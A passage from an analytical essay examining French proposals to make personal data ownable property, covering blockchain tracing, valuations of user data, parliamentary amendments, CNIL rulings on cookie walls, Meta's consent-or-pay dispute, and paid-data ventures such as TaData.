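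A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The function SHA-256 turns the complete works of Zola into 256 bits, and adding one comma changes the result. Buyers can therefore check that a file is unaltered by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the register. To show who supplied the file, the owner signs it by encrypting the hash with a private key. Anyone can decrypt the hash with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority identifies the key's owner. An IP address would be a poor substitute for this signature because it identifies a connection, which several people may share.

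Smart contracts, which Koenig also favours, would trigger payment once the parties met the terms of sale. Peliks and Léger suggest Ethereum, a blockchain that runs such contracts and handles payments in its own currency, ether. They also suggest recording permissions to use data, with their scope and duration, before trying to create a market in the data itself. Such permissions are closer to the copyright-style assignment Koenig had in mind than to an outright sale.

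The report illustrates the idea with Alice, a 19-year-old who opens a social media account in January 2022. For each type of data, such as her age or her photos, she sees what the platform will pay to use it and what she must pay to keep it private. She enters the name of her broker and a contract number, and the smart contract applies the choices she has already made. At the end of the year the broker sends a statement, and either she or the platform pays the difference.

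Hashes and signatures would show only that Alice's file had not changed since she signed it, so she could invent a shopping history, sign it and sell it. In an earlier chapter, Léger and his co-authors foresee such false profiles and expect the market to correct the problem by tying payment to the results of advertising campaigns. That would discourage fraud, but also make an honest seller's income depend on the advertiser's skill.

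Peliks and Léger also acknowledge that nothing stops a buyer from copying data, and write that "a single exchange is enough, in theory, to destroy your own market". Holding data without a matching entry on the blockchain would not prove that a company acquired them illegally, although Peliks and Léger claim it would. The company might, for example, have found the same telephone number in a public directory.

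They cite Sci-Hub to show how hard it would be to enforce ownership across borders. The website offers more than 64 million academic articles, many without the publishers' permission. American courts have ruled against its founder, but the servers are outside the United States and the site kept running.

Private keys also create risks. A thief who stole Alice's key could sell her data, and Alice could falsely claim a theft to escape a contract she regretted. A solicitor handling a house sale checks that the parties are legally able to agree to it, but a smart contract cannot check whether the person signing is under guardianship. Requiring several signatures would reduce these risks. Peliks and Léger expect intermediaries to offer to keep people's keys, which would bring back the trusted middleman that people use blockchains to avoid.

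They consider scale the greatest obstacle, because processing a tiny payment could cost more than the payment itself. Cheaper networks have appeared since 2018, but these don't prevent copying.

### The wallet and its dilemma

In its 2019 report, GenerationLibre gave the blockchain a smaller role. The wallet in its proprietarist model would be online or on an encrypted key, and users could at any time change who had access to which data. The report takes this design from Solid, a project by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. A user could withdraw Facebook's access to her purchase history and give access to a new competitor, or sell the history to a company whose services she had never used. In the contractualist model, companies would set the prices and users could only choose how to pay.

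According to CNIL's *Monetisation of personal data* (2025), Brazil's state-owned company Dataprev has launched a similar initiative, dWallet, to help people make money from their data.

The 2019 report describes a dilemma in its own model, using an argument from the technologist Irina Bolychevsky. Advertisers mostly use data about purchases, visits and interests, which companies produce by recording what people do. If "personal data" means only profile information such as age and address, ownership would change nothing. If it also includes behavioural data, ownership would make the companies' business model unworkable and require a profound change in the legal concept of property.

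The video log poses the same problem here as under Binctin's possession argument, and the problem is hard to avoid. A supermarket, for example, needs a record of each sale for its accounts, refunds and stock control, so the customer's wallet cannot hold the only copy. If the customer owns the record, the shop needs her permission to run its business, unless the law makes an exception for ordinary business uses, which would reduce her ownership to a right to object to certain other uses. The GDPR avoids this dilemma because it can give the customer rights over the record without deciding who owns it.

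MyDataIsRich, a start-up in La Rochelle that the 2019 report presents as compatible with its proposal, also largely avoids the question of who owns the records that other companies keep about people, because its members decide what to supply. They answer questionnaires about their tastes and leisure, and the company sends advertisers the answers in anonymous, aggregated form. It pays members half of its operating revenue. Like the cooperative myCO, it did this without a new property right.

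### What a person's data are worth

Using Facebook's 2018 results, GenerationLibre put the company's advertising revenue at about €32 a year per European user. If Facebook paid out the whole sum, each user would receive about €2.70 a month, and Facebook would have nothing left for staff or servers. If it paid out half, as MyDataIsRich does, each user would receive €16 a year. Binctin's VAT, at the standard French rate of 20%, would bring the State €6.40 a year per user if the tax authorities valued the barter at €32. These amounts would differ today.

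Advertisers pay for a user's attention as well as her data, so the €32 is not the price of her data alone. Benhamou (2018) cites work by Ángel and Rubén Cuevas and J. Gonzales, who estimated the advertising value of a Facebook profile from the time its owner spent on the site. They found that a profile generates value even if its owner never clicks on an advertisement. A user who refuses tracking but keeps scrolling still sees advertisements, so for advertising her data are worth only the extra revenue that targeting brings. Data have other uses too, and Benhamou notes that Amazon uses them to adjust its prices to buyers.

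Benhamou also puts total internet advertising revenue in France in 2017 at €4,094 million. Divided among some 67 million inhabitants, that is about €61 each. Even if every website and platform had handed over all its advertising revenue, the average person would have received around €5 a month.

In a 2015 Ponemon Institute survey that Léger and colleagues cite, consumers asked for much more, an average of $19.60 for sharing one piece of information. The amounts ranged from $2.90 for their gender to $59.80 for health data and $75.80 for passwords. At the exchange rate in the 2019 report, $19.60 is about €16.50, so a single item would cost more than the half share of Facebook's revenue for an entire year.

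The survey measured only the prices people would ask for their data. The high price for passwords probably reflects fear of fraud more than their value to advertisers. People also behave differently when they have an actual offer. The 2019 report describes an experiment at MIT in which students who said they cared about privacy gave away information about themselves and people close to them for small rewards such as free pizza. In another experiment, people were five times more likely to refuse money for their data if they believed the data were protected. GenerationLibre hopes ownership would have a similar effect, because people tend to value things more once they own them. That might make them more careful, but it would also widen the gap between what sellers ask and what buyers offer.

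Buyers offer little because they learn little from a single record. Binctin gives the example that whether one anonymous person likes chocolate is of no interest, but it is useful to know how many people in a population do. The 2019 report accepts that the marginal value of one person's data, meaning what a company would lose by not having that data, is close to zero. Prices in a competitive market tend towards marginal value, so a user could receive far less than an average share.

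It is also unclear how the value of data grows as companies collect more. The introduction to Annales des Mines' *Big Data* (2018) describes value as rising almost exponentially with quantity. According to an annex to GenerationLibre's 2018 report, more data do not always bring a better return, for example in advertising. Both could be true, since combining different kinds of data may reveal patterns that more of the same kind would not.

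Paying people for exactly what they contribute is difficult. Suppose 100 people pool their data and the pool's value is the square of the number of members, or 10,000. If one person leaves, the value falls by 199. Paying all 100 members 199 each would cost 19,900, nearly twice what the pool is worth. If the value is instead the square root of the number of members, or 10, one departure lowers it by about 0.05. Paying everyone that amount would distribute only about half the value and leave the rest to the company. The money would have to be divided by some other rule, such as equal shares or collective bargaining.

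Ownership could make data easier to sell in one respect. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge information without seeing it, but no longer need to pay once they have seen it. A property right would let sellers show their data and still forbid buyers from using it without paying, if sellers could detect the use.

In *Economic models of data*, the economist Belleflamme observes that companies trade only a small fraction of the data they collect. He offers three explanations: data are strategically important to firms, decentralised markets are hard to organise, and individuals lack control over the data they produce. Ownership is meant to address the lack of control. It would not make Google more willing to share a strategic asset, and it would make the market more decentralised by adding millions of small sellers.

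GenerationLibre promised in 2018 to estimate users' income through econometric modelling with researchers at the Toulouse School of Economics. The 2019 report contains no such modelling, and none appears to have followed. In 2019 GenerationLibre wrote that it knew of no theoretical model precise enough to predict what a system of data ownership would look like. Jacques Crémer, an economist at Toulouse, co-wrote *Market Design for Personal Data* with nine others, but the paper has no evident connection with the think tank.

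## What regulators and lawmakers did with the idea

France still had no property right over personal data in May 2026, when Génération Libre asked for one again. Lawmakers debated data ownership both before and after the think tank's first report, and some European rules now resemble the contractualist model in its second. Those rules came mostly from consumer law and a long dispute over Facebook's advertising, both of which predate Koenig's campaign.

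### Amendments in parliament

Two years before GenerationLibre's report, the Assemblée nationale rejected a very different proposal, which would have made some personal data a common good. *Amendement no 564* (Batho and Grandguillaume, 2016), part of the January 2016 debate on a bill for a "digital republic", covered personal data that form an indivisible network and concern several people. Under the amendment, such data would have belonged to nobody, and everyone could have used them, subject to legal controls. Batho and Grandguillaume complained that France's 1978 data protection law considered only "solitary" data, which reveal something about one person. Bellanger later raised the same difficulty against Koenig with his ball of wool.

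An amendment much closer to Koenig's proposal followed on 1 February 2018, a week after GenerationLibre published its report. In *Amendement no 20*, ten members of parliament (Bonnell, Brocard and colleagues, 2018) proposed that citizens who consent to the use of their data should have "moral rights" over the data they generate, directly or through their digital tools. They argued that intellectual property law was incomplete because it ignored personal data, which had in practice become the "quasi-property" of the companies managing them. People could authorise others to use their data and leave the data to their heirs.

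Bonnell and colleagues wanted to insert this right into the article of the intellectual property code that protects producers of databases. In GenerationLibre's report, Landreau had suggested extending the same protection. The overlap suggests that the think tank or Koenig may have influenced the amendment, but its explanatory statement mentions neither, so this is unconfirmed.

The amendment used the term "moral rights", which in French copyright law means the rights an author cannot sell, such as the right to be named as the author of a book. The rights that earn money are called *droits patrimoniaux*, from the same root as *patrimonialité*. Read strictly, the amendment offered people the part of copyright least useful to Koenig's proposal. Its sponsors described it as a first step, but the Assemblée nationale rejected it.

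The withdrawn amendment of April 2019 was an *amendement d'appel*, a type French parliamentarians use to draw a response from the government or the committee, often without expecting to change the law. GenerationLibre said the reply from the finance committee's general rapporteur had opened the way to a separate bill. This is the think tank's own interpretation, and a withdrawn amendment is weak evidence of support.

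Other members of the Assemblée nationale shared Koenig's complaint but wanted a different remedy. The sponsors of one amendment objected that companies hold data "as mere assets" and trade it without leaving a trace. They proposed writing data protection into the Constitution, as many other EU countries had done.

The government did not take up ownership, which Mahjoubi opposed. Official reports on artificial intelligence explored pooling data instead. *La monétisation des données*, a 2022 article by Debet, a law professor at Université Paris Cité, traces this policy to the 2018 report on AI by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. A later official review, led by the parliamentarian Éric Bothorel, continued this approach, recommending databases of general interest to which citizens would voluntarily contribute. This proposal is close to the CNIL's "citizen portability".

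The trade association Syntec Numérique supported the publication of GenerationLibre's second report as a contribution to public discussion but did not adopt its conclusions, according to a notice at the front of the report. Debet dates the ownership debate to the drafting of the GDPR, before GenerationLibre's campaign, and says a debate about "monetisation" had since replaced it. Her bibliography includes the Conseil d'État, the CNIL and several law journals, but neither of GenerationLibre's reports.

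### Paying with data, attention or money

GenerationLibre recommended the contractualist model, one of its two, for the short term because it required little new technology. Under this model, people opening an app for the first time could share their data and see targeted advertising, keep their data and see a large amount of untargeted advertising, or pay to see none. Companies would have to serve people who refused to share.

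The money price is meant to inform users as well as raise revenue. A company would set it at whatever targeted advertising would have earned, so users of an app that charged €80 a year would learn that it made about €80 a year from each user's data. Anyone who thought this was too much could move to a cheaper app, which presumably made less use of personal data.

This reasoning depends on competition. If users can easily leave, a company that charges much more than it would have earned from advertising will lose them. A dominant company can charge more, either to make a larger profit or to push people towards accepting tracking. Its price then reflects its market power more than the value of anyone's data.

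GenerationLibre acknowledges two important defects in the model. The first is that large social networks are valuable because so many people already use them, so users cannot easily go elsewhere and have little influence over prices. The second is the number of contracts, since a user would need one with every app, website and network that now makes money from personal data. To save time, people might stop comparing services, or hand the task to intermediaries and return to their "current apathy". GenerationLibre also concedes that if the dominant networks kept their services free, no rival that charged users could attract them.

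The think tank nevertheless says that people can choose between giving data and paying money only if they own their data. Its main example contradicts this, because Ogury, an advertising company, offered and enforced such a choice without a property right. Ogury supplied software that app publishers used to collect data and target advertisements. When people opened one of these apps, Ogury gave them the same three options as the contractualist model, and it cut off the publisher's access to the data of anyone who declined to share.

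About 40% of users agreed to share their data, compared with more than 90% on platforms such as Google and Facebook. These figures come from GenerationLibre's October 2018 interview with Ogury's chief executive, Jean Canzoneri. GenerationLibre concluded that asking people explicitly was enough to make them more protective of their data.

That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it. A proper test would randomly show some users of one app the three options and others the usual terms. Ogury's users were using different apps from Google's and Facebook's users, and people may accept Google's terms because they find Google harder to do without. The 40% figure also leaves out how many of the remaining users chose to pay and how many chose untargeted advertising. If nearly all of them chose the advertising, they showed that they disliked tracking but not that they would pay to avoid it.

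An older French case suggests that the default setting matters a great deal. More than two million people a year were paying La Poste to redirect their mail when the CNIL examined the service in its annual report for 2002. According to Debet, La Poste could sell their new addresses unless they ticked a box to object, and about 20% ticked the box. So roughly 80% shared their data when they had to act to stop it, compared with 40% when Ogury made people choose. This comparison is also rough, because a postal address in 2002 is very different from a phone's data in 2018. A regulator can require companies to ask people first without giving them ownership of their data, and the GDPR already does so wherever a company relies on consent.

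### Cookie walls

A cookie wall blocks people from a website if they refuse tracking. In July 2019, two months before GenerationLibre presented the contractualist model, the CNIL declared that cookie walls broke the GDPR, because people who can't enter without agreeing have not consented freely. Debet recounts that the Conseil d'État overruled the CNIL in June 2020, holding that the need for free consent did not justify a general ban. The CNIL had to judge each case and consider whether people who refused had a real and satisfactory alternative.

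The CNIL then had to work out when payment could be that alternative. In a May 2021 statement on cookie walls and monetisation, which Debet cites, it maintained that nobody has a property right over personal data. In May 2022 it published criteria for cookie walls. A publisher may charge people who refuse tracking a reasonable price, which the publisher should be able to justify. The CNIL set no maximum. People who pay should in principle receive only the trackers that the site needs to work.

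A French newspaper may therefore let readers choose between accepting tracking and paying a fee, which are two of the three options in the contractualist model. It does not have to offer the third, free access with untargeted advertising. That option became the main issue in the European dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### Meta and consent or pay

The dispute began over Facebook's legal ground for using people's data. Debet explains that in April 2017 the CNIL found the company had no valid ground for targeted advertising. The CNIL reasoned that users had not given free, specific and informed consent, that the company's economic interest did not outweigh their rights, and that a social network could operate without targeting advertisements.

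Facebook later tried to rely on its contract with users instead of asking for their consent. The GDPR allows a company to use data when this is necessary to perform a contract, as when a shop uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel. If users had agreed to pay for Facebook with their data, the company could have argued that it was only collecting the agreed price. Treating data as a price would have weakened people's control over it, because they can withdraw consent at any time but cannot simply stop paying for something they have bought.

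The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected this use of contractual necessity. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million for relying on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that users who refuse such processing must be able to use an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between being tracked for advertising and paying for a subscription, which started at €9.99 a month.

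Meta's subscription is a useful test of GenerationLibre's theory that a price would reveal the value of data. It cost about €120 a year, nearly four times the think tank's 2018 figure of €32 in advertising revenue per European user. Part of the gap arose because revenue had grown and the fee also covered Instagram. In November 2024 Meta cut the price by 40%, to €5.99 a month. Pressure from regulators is a more plausible explanation for the cut than a 40% fall in the value of users' data within a year. A user who took either price as a measure of what Meta earned from her could therefore have been badly misled.

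In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on "consent or pay" models, in which users must either accept tracking or pay a fee. The Board said that large platforms offering only those two options will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent. It said they should consider adding a free alternative without behavioural advertising, such as one with advertisements based on the page a person is viewing. The Board did not ban fees, but it warned against making data protection something people have to pay for.

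The European Commission reached a similar conclusion under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining people's data across services, and to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to those who refuse. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because Meta had originally made users choose between tracking and payment, without offering such a service. By the time of the fine, Meta had added a free option with less personalised advertising. In December 2025 the Commission acknowledged Meta's further commitment to give users an effective choice between full personalisation and sharing less data, starting in January 2026. The Commission said it would then gather evidence on how the change worked.

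GenerationLibre's model had included a free option without targeting since 2019, so on this point it was closer to the Board's opinion than Meta's original offer was. But the think tank took the idea from companies such as Ogury, while the Board derived its position from the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given.

The two versions also differ in how they treat people who choose the free option. GenerationLibre expected these people to be "submerged" in advertising, because untargeted advertisements earn less and the company would need to show more of them. Under the GDPR, people must be able to refuse consent without being penalised. An app that showed ten times as many advertisements to those who refused would probably fail that test. The same problem arose in 2024, when Meta said that people who chose less personalised advertising would see some advertisements they could not skip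 for a few seconds.

### When data count as payment

Courts and regulators have been more willing to treat data as payment in consumer law. In 2014 France's Unfair Terms Commission, an advisory body, described users' data as what they give in return for using a social network. Paris courts took a similar view in cases about Twitter, Google and Facebook in 2018 and 2019. Debet explains that the judges had to establish that these contracts were not free of charge before they could apply the consumer rules against unfair terms. Koenig had said much the same about "free" services, but the commission had reached this view more than three years before his report.

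The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and digital services extended consumer protection to contracts in which people provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet a legal obligation. If someone opens a social media account with a name and email address, and the company also uses those details for marketing, that person can demand a remedy when the service is faulty.

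The Commission's 2015 proposal for the directive described data as a "counter-performance", the legal term for what one party gives in exchange. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions, objected in 2017. He compared the market in personal data to the market in live human organs, and said that the existence of either was no reason for legislators to approve it. Falque-Pierrotin made the same comparison when she warned Koenig about kidneys. The final directive avoided the term and stated that personal data are not a commodity, but it kept the protection for consumers.

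The two positions can be reconciled. European law recognises the exchange when doing so gives consumers a remedy against a bad service, but it does not let the company use the exchange to justify keeping a person's data after they withdraw consent.

### TaData and paid questionnaires

TaData, a French company, offered to pay people aged 15 to 25 for their data. Users would answer questionnaires on topics such as their interests, choose which partner companies could receive the answers, and grant a licence to use them. They would get €3 to €5 for each use, by bank transfer or in gift vouchers.

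After receiving a complaint, the CNIL opened an inquiry into TaData. It closed the inquiry "for the moment" in October 2020, because the company had not begun operating and the European Data Protection Board was working on paid data. The CNIL neither approved nor prohibited the business, but said it would talk to the company about making the service fully compliant. The Board put payment for personal data on its agenda in December 2021, but Debet found that it had still published nothing on the subject by mid-2022.

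TaData had precedents. In the 1990s the CNIL examined Consodata, a company that built a consumer database from questionnaires. The CNIL found that people mostly filled them in to get vouchers or free samples, and often didn't realise that the company would sell their answers. TaData at least told people what they were selling. In 2019 *Le Monde* reported on a more intrusive scheme, in which Facebook paid volunteers, some of them teenagers, €20 a month to let it monitor almost everything they did on their phones, including their conversations and photographs. The app used for the scheme broke Apple's App Store rules.

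In Debet's view, a company such as TaData can lawfully pay people for permission to use their data, but it cannot buy the data. People keep all their rights under the GDPR, regardless of the contract's terms. Debet's analysis undercuts GenerationLibre's claim that people need ownership to gain the *fructus*, the income from their data. They can already earn that income, though the company paying them gets much less than it would from a sale.

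If a student receives €5 for her answers and withdraws her consent the next day, TaData cannot ask for the money back and must make sure that its partners stop using the answers on the basis of that consent. This protects her better than a copyright-style assignment, which would make her compensate the company before withdrawing, but it leaves the company worse off. Debet questions whether such a contract is valid, because the Civil Code annuls a paid contract if what one side receives is illusory or derisory, and permission that the student can cancel at any moment might meet that description.

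Debet thinks a business like this probably has to count on most people never bothering to withdraw. If so, the companies that pay people for their data may depend on the same apathy that GenerationLibre wanted payment to overcome.

Debet reports that marketers could buy an email address for roughly 10 to 30 cents, and a postal address with a telephone number for 9 to 15 cents. TaData's lowest payment was ten times the highest of these prices. Fresh answers about someone's interests may be worth more than an address, but to make a profit, TaData would have needed partners willing to pay much more for them. An earlier company, Yes Profile, had offered between 30 cents and €3 per campaign.

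Selling the answers on would also require detailed consent. The CNIL's 2022 guidance on commercial data allows a single tick-box for passing data to partners who will send marketing emails, but only if the person can see a complete list of those partners. Each partner then has its own GDPR duties, such as telling people where it got their data. Debet observes that most websites don't give a precise list. When a website doesn't, the partner should email the person to ask for consent before sending any marketing.

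The EU has since regulated intermediaries between people and the companies that want their data, through the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The Act covers data cooperatives as well as commercial services. An intermediary must register with a national authority and may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. These rules address part of GenerationLibre's worry that intermediaries would take over people's choices, but they do not create ownership of data, and people cannot sign away their GDPR rights to an intermediary. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making registration voluntary to reduce the burden on companies that wanted to enter the market.
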